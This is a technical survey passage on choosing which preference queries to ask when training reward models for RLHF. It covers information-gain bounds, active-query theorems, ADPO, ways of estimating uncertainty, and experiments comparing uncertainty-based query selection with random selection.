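If the information gain is zero, so is the value of the query. When the gain is small but not zero, the value can't exceed a ceiling that depends on the gain. Scale the value of every plan to lie between 0 and 1, and write $v(\pi, w)$ for the value of plan $\pi$ if reward function $w$ is right. Let $\pi_0$ be the best plan before the answer and $\pi_q$ the best plan after answer $q$. The expected value of information (EVOI) is

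$$\text{EVOI} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,\mathbb{E}[v(\pi_q, w) \mid q]\,\big] - \mathbb{E}[v(\pi_0, w)]$$

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Before the answer, no plan has a higher expected value than $\pi_0$. Replacing $\pi_0$ with $\pi_q$ in the last term can therefore only make that term smaller and the difference larger:

$$\text{EVOI} \le \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,\mathbb{E}[v(\pi_q, w) \mid q] - \mathbb{E}[v(\pi_q, w)]\,\big]$$

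2. The bracket now compares the expected value of a single plan under the beliefs after the answer and the beliefs before it. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that the answer shifts from some reward functions to others.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old: the average, under the new beliefs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. It is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.
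4. The average of $\sqrt{D/2}$ over the possible answers is at most the square root of the average of $D/2$, because the square root is a concave function. The average of $D$ over the answers is the information gain.

Together these steps give

$$\text{EVOI} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{information gain}}$$

Query B, for example, has an information gain of 0.714 bits, or 0.495 nats, so its ceiling is 0.50. Suppose there are two plans. The first is worth 1 under w1 and w2 and 0 under w3 and w4, and the second is the reverse. Before the answer, either plan has an expected value of 0.5. After the answer, the better plan has an expected value of 0.95. The query therefore raises the expected value by 0.45, which is close to the ceiling.

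But a high information gain doesn't guarantee any value. If one plan were right for w1 and w3 and the other for w2 and w4, query B would have the same information gain but no value.

The ceiling also falls slowly as the information gain falls. Query B has nearly five times the information gain of query D, but its ceiling is only about twice as high (0.50 against 0.23). A query with a gain of just 0.01 nats could still be worth up to 0.07, and the inequality guarantees that a query is worth less than 0.01 only if its gain is below 0.0002 nats. The inequality can therefore justify discarding queries with almost no information gain, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the remaining queries to another. The ceiling also depends on how much the plans differ in value, and is only a tenth as high if all their values lie within a range of 0.1.

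### A guarantee for asking only when unsure

Under stronger assumptions, a system can skip every query below an uncertainty threshold without losing anything. Ji, He and Gu (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* for a system that works in rounds. In each round, the system receives a prompt and draws one response at random as a baseline. It then picks the response with the highest optimistic score, which is the response's estimated advantage over the baseline plus a bonus for uncertainty. Finally, it decides whether to ask a person to compare two responses.

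The reward is assumed to be linear in $d$ known features. Let $x$ be the difference in features between the two responses. The system requests a label, that is, a person's answer, only if

$$\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x} > \Gamma, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the pairs already compared, and the small term $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible from the start. The left-hand side is the length of $x$ in the inverse covariance norm, which is large when $x$ points in a direction that earlier comparisons have barely covered. The matrix $\Sigma$ plays the same role as $M$ in D-optimal design, except that each comparison counts in full even if its answer was predictable.

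Suppose there is a single feature, $\lambda = 1$, and every pair differs by one unit. After $n$ labels, the left-hand side of the rule is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. The system therefore stops after three queries if the threshold is 0.5, and after 15 if it is 0.25.

The same thing happens with many features. The proof is known as the elliptical potential argument, after the ellipsoid of plausible weights that shrinks with each label:

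1. Every labelled pair has $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x > \Gamma^2$. By the determinant identity used for D-optimal design, each label multiplies $\det \Sigma$ by more than $1+\Gamma^2$.
2. After $N$ labels, the determinant has therefore grown by a factor of more than $(1+\Gamma^2)^N$, which is exponential in $N$.
3. If no feature difference is longer than $L$, then $N$ of them can increase the determinant by a factor of at most $\left(1 + NL^2/(d\lambda)\right)^d$. For a fixed number of features, this is only polynomial in $N$.
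4. An exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial, so $N$ can't keep growing. It stays below roughly $d/\Gamma^2$ times a logarithmic factor, however many rounds there are.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues put the limit at $16\,d\,\Gamma^{-2}\ln(3LB/\Gamma)$ labels, where $B$ is the maximum length of the true weight vector.

It remains to show that the skipped rounds do no harm. The measure of harm is regret, the total amount by which the chosen responses fall short of the best ones. Ji and colleagues assume a minimum gap $\Delta$, so that any response that isn't the best for its prompt is worse by at least $\Delta$. They set the threshold in proportion to $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In a round without a query, the system's choice can then fall short of the best response by less than $\Delta$. No response falls short by an amount between zero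 and $\Delta$, so the choice must be optimal. All the regret comes from the rounds with queries, and their number is limited. With high probability, and again apart from logarithmic factors,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{number of queries} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds $T$. If the same algorithm requested a label in every round, its regret bound would be $d\sqrt{T}$.

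The result also requires that the features and weights be bounded and that the probability of each answer keep changing with the reward difference. $\Delta$ must be known in advance to set the threshold, although Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values in practice. They call the gap assumption mild because people can't distinguish nearly equal responses, which can then count as equally good. But the theorem requires a real gap, and a language model can produce so many responses that some are likely to be nearly tied.

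The bounds are also far too loose to predict label counts for language models. Mistral 7B has 4,096 features, and Ji and colleagues report a smallest gap of 0.5 on a ten-point scale in one common dataset, or 0.05 if the rewards run from 0 to 1. That makes $d^2/\Delta^2$ about 6.7 billion, while the dataset has about 62,000 comparisons. The theorem is useful because it shows that querying can stop, but it doesn't show that a different rule would need more labels. It also doesn't rely on uncertainty alone, since the system applies the threshold to a response that already looks promising.

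### The language-model version

Ji and colleagues also built a practical method, active direct preference optimization (ADPO), which extends direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It derives a reward from how much more likely a response has become since preference training began. ADPO computes this reward for both responses and requests a label if the difference is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

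Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover ADPO. The theoretical rule selects comparisons unlike those people have already made, whereas ADPO selects pairs for which a single model predicts that either response is about equally likely to be preferred. In effect, ADPO uses least-confidence sampling with a cut-off. For example, it would always select a pair of identical responses, which the theoretical rule would never do.

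The main experiment started from Zephyr-Beta, a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The threshold was 1.3, so ADPO requested a label whenever the model gave its favoured response a probability of about 79% or less. All labels came from an existing dataset, so nobody answered questions during training. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks: ARC (science questions), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense).

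| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 59.79 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.90 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 |

ADPO scored higher than DPO with about a quarter of the labels. In a second experiment, using a model based on Google's Gemma 7B, it scored 67.24 with 3,652 labels, against 64.67 for DPO with 6,751. However, most of the gain for Zephyr-Beta came from TruthfulQA. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, ADPO was slightly behind DPO with Zephyr-Beta (7.20 against 7.41 on MT-Bench) but ahead with the Gemma model.

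The pseudo-labels account for nearly all of the improvement in score. Without them, ADPO did no better than DPO, although it used 45% fewer labels. The proof that predictable answers are worthless applies to systems that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so this result doesn't contradict it. A neural network changes whenever it trains on an example, even if the label only repeats its own prediction. The model was also somewhat overconfident. It gave each pseudo-label a probability above 79%, but about 24% of them disagreed with the dataset.

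It is also unclear how much of the label saving came from choosing uncertain pairs. DPO, which doesn't select its pairs, almost stopped improving on ARC after about 30,000 labels, and even earlier on the other two benchmarks. In Ji and colleagues' 2024 version, which used a lighter form of fine-tuning and six benchmarks, DPO averaged 58.60 after 35,700 labels and 58.66 after all 62,000. An unselected half of the data may therefore have been almost as good as the half that ADPO chose.

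To find out whether uncertainty predicts which queries help most, researchers have to compare it with random selection, using the same number of labels and otherwise identical training. Kaufmann and colleagues report that uncertainty scores often do better than random selection in such comparisons, but that random selection is sometimes competitive. They consider it an open question which acquisition function suits which situation.

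## How is uncertainty measured when the reward model is a neural network?

A comparison with random selection tests the acquisition function and the uncertainty estimates together. If the estimates are poor, even an ideal formula will rank the queries badly. In the worked examples, the system had four reward functions with known probabilities. But training a neural network produces only one setting of its parameters, and therefore one reward for each behaviour. Researchers have to add something to the network to get the disagreement between reward functions that the formulas require.

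### Why not compute the posterior

Bayes' rule applies to a network's parameters just as it did to the table-cleaning robot's two reward functions, because every setting of the parameters is a possible reward function. But the rescaling step is difficult because it requires a sum over all the settings. If each of 100 parameters could take only ten values, there would be $10^{100}$ settings, and reward models for language can have billions of parameters. Sampling methods avoid the sum by moving from setting to setting and visiting the probable ones more often. With unlimited time they can recover the exact posterior, but *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes them as computationally prohibitive for large models. A Gaussian approximation over all the parameters is also impractical, because for nine billion parameters its covariance matrix would have 81 billion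 billion entries.

An acquisition function needs only a realistic spread of predictions, though, not the probabilities of the parameters. Osband and colleagues illustrate how to check the spread with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck, where the network gives each label 50%. The drawing may be ambiguous, in which case one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's, or the network may have had too little data, in which case the first label shows what the second will be. Osband and colleagues therefore judge methods by their joint predictions for several labels.

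The same check works for queries. Suppose two people share a reward function and answer the same query independently. For query A in the earlier table, the chance that both pick the first option is 0.25. For query B it is 0.4525, because the two answers depend on the same unknown reward function. The difference, 0.2025, is B's variance.

### Ensembles of whole networks

The most direct substitute for a posterior is to train several reward models and treat them as samples from it. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three models on its own bootstrap sample, a set of answers drawn at random with replacement from the original set and equal to it in size. Each sample omits about 37% of the original answers. The models' predictions agree where many answers bear on a point, because every model trains on enough of them, but differ where only one or two do, because some models train on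 none of them.

Three models give a very rough estimate of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper about penalising uncertain rewards during training, puts the relative error of the variance at $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, which is 71% for five members and 100% for three. If one query's true variance is twice another's, and the predictions are independent and normally distributed, three models will rank the two queries in the wrong order one time in three, and five models about one time in four. In a pool of thousands of candidates, some will reach the top of the ranking only because their three predictions happened to land far apart.

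More ensemble members would reduce the error, but each is another full network to train and store. Osband and colleagues note that practical ensembles often have ten or fewer members.

### Small heads and epistemic networks

Most of a language-model reward model is a pretrained network, called the backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a vector. A small final part, the head, turns that vector into a reward. Many heads can share one backbone with little extra computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) uses this design in a pipeline for collecting preference data. Its heads are shallow networks on a frozen backbone, and it uses the mean of the heads' rewards as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

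Heads that learn from the same vectors and the same answers tend to end up alike, so they need some lasting source of disagreement. Osband and colleagues provide one in the epinet, a small network added to an existing one. It belongs to a wider class they call epistemic neural networks, which take an extra input $z$, the epistemic index. Changing $z$ changes the prediction, and the amount of change represents the uncertainty that more data could remove. An ordinary ensemble also fits this definition, with $z$ as the number of the member. For the epinet, $z$ is a random vector, and the output is

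$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the ordinary prediction and $\phi(x)$ the features from inside the base network. Training adjusts $\sigma^L$ but not the prior function $\sigma^P$, which keeps its random initial weights.

Suppose that for one kind of response the prior function adds 2 to the reward under one value of $z$ and subtracts 2 under another. If the answers imply a reward of 1 and $\mu$ is zero, the trained part learns −1 in the first case and +3 in the second, so both predictions equal 1. For a kind of response that no answer covers, the trained part stays near zero, so the predictions still disagree by about 4. In practice the correction spreads to responses with similar features, so how fast the gap closes depends on the size of the prior function and the design of the network.

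On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an epinet added to one frozen network made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks. The network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks, and adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images. Labels for photographs contain little noise, however, and Osband and colleagues point out that bootstrapping can help when noise is high and varies between inputs, as in people's preferences.

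Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a related design into a reward model with nine billion parameters. They used an ensemble of 100 members, each with a small fixed prior network and a small trainable one, and estimated that this added well under 5% to the parameter count. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs, and the system selects the pair whose predicted choice varies most among the 100 members. A simulator trained on human feedback then chose between the two responses. The researchers measured how good the trained language model became, but did not separately test whether the variance tracked the reward model's errors.

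### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes a single trained network and estimates how far its parameters could move before they fitted the answers noticeably worse. It has three steps:

1. Train the reward model as usual, to find the parameters $\theta^*$ with the highest posterior probability.
2. Compute the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta^*$. A sharply curved loss means that the answers determine the parameters closely.
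3. Treat the posterior as a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance $H^{-1}$.

Suppose the model has one parameter, $\theta$, the reward difference between two kinds of response. There is no prior, and people have preferred the first kind in 7 comparisons out of 10. The best estimate of $\theta$ is $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85. The curvature is $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$, which gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2.1}$, or 0.69. A range of two standard deviations either way corresponds to preference probabilities from 37% to 90%. If people preferred the first kind in 70 comparisons out of 100, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to 60% to 78%.

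*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes three problems with using the full Hessian of a large network. Computing it requires a pass through a growing dataset, storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters, and the matrix may not define a valid Gaussian. The method therefore computes the exact Hessian only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, giving a matrix of about 262,000 entries. The acquisition function then uses samples from the resulting Gaussian to combine exploration with a preference for strong responses.

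In Cercola and colleagues' language-model experiment, training adjusted about 6 million parameters, but the uncertainty estimate treats nearly all of them as known exactly. They describe the estimates as calibrated, though their experiments measure the accuracy of the reward model's predictions and not the calibration.

### Linear confidence widths

When the backbone is fixed and the head is linear, there is a simpler measure. The Laplace approximation, like D-optimal design, gives each comparison a weight $p(1-p)$ that depends on the current reward estimate, so every update changes the weights of all earlier comparisons. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study comparing uncertainty methods, Das and colleagues avoid this by leaving the weights out. The width is then $\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}$, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' vectors. Ji and colleagues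 compare this same quantity with a threshold. The system can update $\Sigma$ after each answer by adding one term.

Without the weights, the width depends only on which comparisons people have answered, not on which answers they gave, so a bad early reward estimate can't distort it. However, it also doesn't increase after a run of surprising answers.

The next table sets the methods side by side, with $d$ for the length of the backbone's vector.

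| Method | Trained parts | Uncertainty estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of whole networks | several full reward models | variance of their predictions | training and memory grow with each member |
| Small heads | many heads, usually on a frozen backbone | variance of their predictions | one backbone plus the heads |
| Epinet | a small addition to one network | variation of the prediction with $z$ | less than a second network |
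| Last-layer Laplace | one reward model | Gaussian spread from $H^{-1}$ | a $d \times d$ matrix, recomputed after retraining |
| Linear width | one linear head | $\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}$ | a $d \times d$ matrix, updated after each answer |

### When the members are wrong together

Every method in the table except the first usually relies on a single backbone. Most ensembles of whole language models do too, because their members start from the same pretrained network. If a frozen backbone gives two responses the same vector, each head gives both responses the same reward, so the heads' disagreement about the pair is zero, even if people would strongly prefer one response.

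Gleave and Irving (2022) revealed this problem in an early experiment, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They tested whether an ensemble could choose which summaries of Reddit posts people should compare. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, then trained the whole network on preferences. To make the members differ more, they also randomly weighted each comparison by either 0 or 2 for each member, so each member ignored about half the data.

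The pool held 92,858 comparisons that people had already answered. To choose each query, the system drew 16 comparisons at random, kept the one with the highest score and revealed its answer, until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving tried three rules against random selection:

- the comparison the model was least sure how to predict
- the comparison with the highest variance among the members
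- Thompson sampling, which draws one member at random and takes the item to which that member gives the highest predicted reward

Over five runs, none of the rules did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 answers and on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training.

Gleave and Irving then looked for the cause. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate artificial answers, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. This let them measure a new ensemble's error on each comparison as the divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation. Larger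 models did slightly better. The bootstrap weights made no significant difference.

Their explanation was that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because it stays close to that model, but this also leaves the members little room to disagree. They suggested training several smaller language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into pretraining, but tested neither idea, so their explanation remained a conjecture.

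The weak correlation between disagreement and error also may not account for the whole result. If the two were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 would still put the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 at around the 70th percentile of error, on average. Choosing these harder comparisons might have helped a little, but there wasn't much to gain. Trained on all the human data, the same model agreed with people's choices on only 62% of the test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Gleave and Irving suggest that random selection may be hard to beat on such a narrow task, and that newly written pairs might be more informative than those in an existing pool.

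### Disagreement that has nothing to do with missing data

An ensemble can also disagree in ways that no answer would resolve, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. If one head gives two responses rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 7 and 6, both predict a 73% chance that the first wins, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two heads is 2.8. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. Measuring disagreement in the predicted choice instead, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the problem entirely.

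A related error arises when a system combines the uncertainties of two responses as if they were independent. *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues both put an interval around each reward and compute the best and worst cases for the comparison. If two copies of the same response each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the intervals extend two standard deviations on each side, the computed probability of preferring the first copy runs from 12% to 88%, even though every head puts it at 50%. A rule that selects the widest interval can then pick near-duplicates.

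*RewardUQ* keeps its heads diverse with a second penalty, which holds each head near its random starting weights. How much the heads disagree therefore depends partly on those weights and on the penalty's strength, which the designer chooses. The best strength depended on the base model and ranged from 0 to 1, the whole range tried.

These problems are worst at the start of training, when a good choice of queries could save the most labels. Asghari and colleagues give examples from their reward model before it had seen any answers. One prompt asks whether a comment expresses a positive or negative sentiment. Of the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Since the heads had no information about preferences yet, they presumably disagreed more about the second pair because the backbone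 gave those responses less similar vectors. Early uncertainty therefore measures distance between pretrained features, which is a sensible guide only if those features separate what people care about.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, a reward model might predict 60 comparisons with 60% confidence and 40 with 90% confidence. If it is right on 60% of the first group and 75% of the second, the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

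Good calibration doesn't show that a model can tell noise from missing data. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was well calibrated, and more so with more data, but the disagreement among its members was still a weak guide to its errors. A model that gave 50% for every comparison would be perfectly calibrated if the order of the two options were random, yet it would be useless for choosing queries. Calibration of the uncertainty estimates matters most when the system queries above a threshold, because estimates double what they should be would make it ask far too many queries. It matters less when the system ranks queries by variance, since doubling every variance leaves the ranking unchanged.

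*RewardUQ* tests both aspects. It compares a set of 20 small heads, a linear head with confidence widths, and two methods that adjust more of the language model. One trains eight sets of small additions to the network's weights, called LoRA adapters. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units before the final layer and records how much the reward changes. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned from 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and were tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. The main score rises for correct predictions in which the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap, and falls for wrong ones.

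The linear head did best in most settings, but the small heads did better on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The size and starting point of the language model mattered more than the uncertainty method. Methods with a frozen backbone improved a great deal when the backbone had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from such a model is useful for a team that can download one, but it doesn't help with preferences unlike those in the 26 million pairs. Larger models also tended to be overconfident. *RewardUQ* did not use its estimates to choose queries, so it doesn't show how many labels a better score would save.

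*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) checks uncertainty estimates more directly, by sorting test examples by estimated uncertainty and measuring prediction error on the least uncertain half. If the estimates track error, the error on that half should be noticeably lower than on the whole test set.

Hahami and colleagues trace part of the calibration problem to the labels. A person who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both produce the same label, "first option preferred". They recommend recording each person's confidence and training on it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities. They report no experiments.

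### Why output entropy is a poor stand-in

The entropy of the probabilities a language model assigns to the words it might write is easy to compute, but it measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain the reward is. Asked to name a colour, a model may give a dozen answers that everyone rates equally, so the entropy is high even though there is nothing to learn about the reward. If a model always refuses a certain request, its entropy on that prompt is almost zero, yet the reward model's prediction of whether people approve of the refusal may be very uncertain. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, increases the entropy without changing the reward model.

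Some responses differ only in wording, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Semantic entropy ignores these differences by grouping responses with the same meaning before computing the entropy, but it still describes the model that writes the responses. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) lists a method that gives semantic entropy to the reward model as an input feature. This is safer because the reward model can learn from people's answers whether the entropy is related to quality.

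A useful query still requires varied responses, so Asghari and colleagues draw each token, a word or piece of a word, from the five most likely candidates. They then use the variance among the heads to decide which two responses to show.

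## Does choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random?

Choosing by uncertainty sometimes beats choosing at random, but the size of the gain varies widely. In the most favourable experiments, a system that chose its queries needed about a tenth as many answers as one that didn't, while in the least favourable, the chosen queries produced a worse model than random ones. Some of the best-known results don't come from fair comparisons, because the systems compared differ in more than how they pick queries.

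### Simulated robots and Atari games

To see how much their disagreement score contributed, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation in which they replaced it with random selection and left the rest of the training unchanged. Because this took many runs, a program answered in place of people and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The budget was 700 answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

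Choosing queries by disagreement had no consistent advantage over random selection, and on some tasks it did worse. Labelling errors can't explain this, because the labels came from a program that made none. Christiano and colleagues blamed the disagreement score, which they described as a crude approximation to the uncertainty in the reward. They thought the expected value of information would be a better criterion but left that for later work. The score relied on only three reward models, which may have been too few to rank queries reliably. Its influence was also limited, since a quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start.

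### Four ways to choose two responses

A selection rule for language models can use the predicted reward of the responses, the uncertainty about that reward, or both. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared rules of each kind. For every prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses, and an agent chose two of them for comparison. There were four agents:

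- The passive agent takes two responses at random, which is the usual practice.
- The Boltzmann agent has a single reward model and picks a response with reward $r$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours high rewards. At $\tau = 0.1$, it is about 7.4 times as likely to pick a response with a reward of 1.0 as one with a reward of 0.8.
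- The infomax agent has an ensemble of ten small reward models on a shared backbone. It picks the pair for which their predictions of the preferred response have the highest variance.
- The double Thompson sampling agent uses the same kind of ensemble. It draws one reward model at random and takes the response that model rates highest, then draws again and takes the second model's favourite. If both favourites are the same response, it redraws up to 30 times before settling for a random second response.

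The passive agent uses neither reward nor uncertainty, the Boltzmann agent uses only reward, and infomax uses only uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling uses both, because it compares responses that each have some chance of being the best.

To see how the last two differ, suppose four reward models are equally likely to be right and a prompt has four responses.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
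|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| S | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Only P and Q are candidates for the best response. The models disagree mildly about which is better, each giving one or the other a 73% chance, so the variance for this pair is 0.053. R and S are poor under every model, but the models disagree sharply about which is worse, and the variance is 0.205. Infomax therefore selects R and S, although the answer would not help choose between P and Q. Double Thompson sampling selects P and Q, because every model ranks one of them highest.

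In the experiment, a simulator built on the much larger Gemini Pro answered the queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons, and it predicted people's choices correctly about 75% of the time. It drew each answer at random from its predicted probabilities, so it answered a repeated query the same way only about 62% of the time. The agents asked up to about 40,000 queries in batches of 32, updating their reward models after each batch.

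The language model never changed. To measure progress, each agent's reward model picked the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 test prompts, and the simulator compared that choice with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

Averaged over five runs, active selection led to faster learning and higher win rates than passive selection. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance of 30,000 passive queries with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses already known to be poor, as in the example, but they didn't test this explanation.

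The comparison with the Boltzmann agent is the best evidence that uncertainty contributed to the gain. Boltzmann selection at a low temperature was the best rule found for a single reward model, and double Thompson sampling with an ensemble still clearly beat it. Both kinds of reward model predicted individual answers about equally well, so the ensemble was not simply more accurate. It was much better at joint predictions, which show whether a model can tell noise from missing data.

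On one test prompt, the simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann agent's reward model came to rate the second higher and never switched back. Double Thompson sampling also rated the second higher at some points, but its uncertainty range still included the possibility that the first was better, and further answers corrected the error.

The tenfold saving overstates the effect of uncertainty alone. The test scores an agent on finding the best of 100 responses, but a random pair includes the best response only 2% of the time. Any rule that favours promising responses therefore collects answers more relevant to the test. Comparing infomax with the passive agent better isolates the effect of uncertainty, and infomax was strongest in the early rounds.

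### When the language model learns too

In 2026, members of the same group repeated the test with a language model that improved during training. Asghari and colleagues report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match conventional training on 200,000. The conventional method was offline, meaning it gathered every answer before training began, using responses from the original model. The tenfold gain therefore includes the benefits of both choosing queries and updating the model as answers come in.

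Asghari and colleagues' online baseline allows a fairer comparison. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 answers and picks two of 16 responses at random. The full method is almost the same but picks the pair by ensemble variance. They report that this gave a further large improvement, but they state how many fewer answers it needs only relative to offline training. The full method also used a larger reward head, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a larger head didn't help the other methods.

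The full method uses essentially the infomax rule that lagged in the 2024 experiment. The rule may have worked better this time because the language model was learning, so its responses improved and fewer queries were wasted on poor ones. It may also have helped that the reward model's backbone was being trained, whereas in 2024 it was frozen. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The paper's largest claim is a projected thousandfold reduction in data, with one million answers matching the performance of one billion offline answers. This projection comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to the win rates and extending it. The longest offline run had 200,000 answers, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times that amount.

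### Simpler scores and smaller gains

Other groups have looked for scores that need no ensemble. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined two of them with DPO. The method has two steps:

1. Rank a large batch of prompts by the entropy of the language model's output, and keep the highest.
2. Write two responses to each remaining prompt, and keep the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward.

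In one study, active selection raised the win rate by 1 to 6% on average compared with random selection. The experiments tested models with about one billion parameters on writing text with a given sentiment and on summarising. GPT-4 was the labeller because it gave the same answer to a repeated query more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 60% for GPT-3.5.

The second step picks the pairs whose answer the model is most confident about, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Muldrew and colleagues argue that the model learns the most from these pairs when its prediction is wrong. In DPO, a pair's weight in the update is the probability the model gave to the losing response. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning, the weight is 0.05 when the labeller picks that response and 0.95 when the labeller picks the other. If the model gives each response a 50% chance,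 the weight is 0.5 either way.

If the model is calibrated, it is wrong about 5% of the time on such pairs, so their average weight is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of the weight of a toss-up. A confident pair has the same average weight as a toss-up only if the model is wrong half the time. Muldrew and colleagues expect many mistakes early in training, so the score might help then and become harmful later. However, the update depends on how much the two responses differ as well as on the weight, and pairs with a large reward difference may well differ more in content. In the first round, the score can't rank pairs because DPO's implied reward measures change since preference training began, so every difference is zero.

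In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested these opposing ideas in a single benchmark of eight selection methods, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method chose pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal rewards, and another chose those with the largest predicted difference. Others included D-optimal design, a method based on information gain, and a method that used only the responses' features, not the predicted rewards.

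Shen and colleagues applied D-optimal design to the last layer of the reward model. They compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Two classical designs of this kind performed best and were the most stable across datasets and models. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also made the labels more useful. The choice of score affected the results in this benchmark, so the failure of one uncertainty score doesn't show that others will fail.

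Choosing queries by uncertainty can also produce many near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty led to redundant choices. Its method adds a term that spreads the chosen prompts across the model's feature space, and it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences.

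### Where random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive negative result. It followed the two-step method of Muldrew and colleagues but used newer language models and more labellers. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (the number before each B is the approximate size in billions of parameters). The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each.

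Each policy first learned from good example responses. It then trained with online DPO, in which the current policy writes responses during training and a judge compares them. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety).

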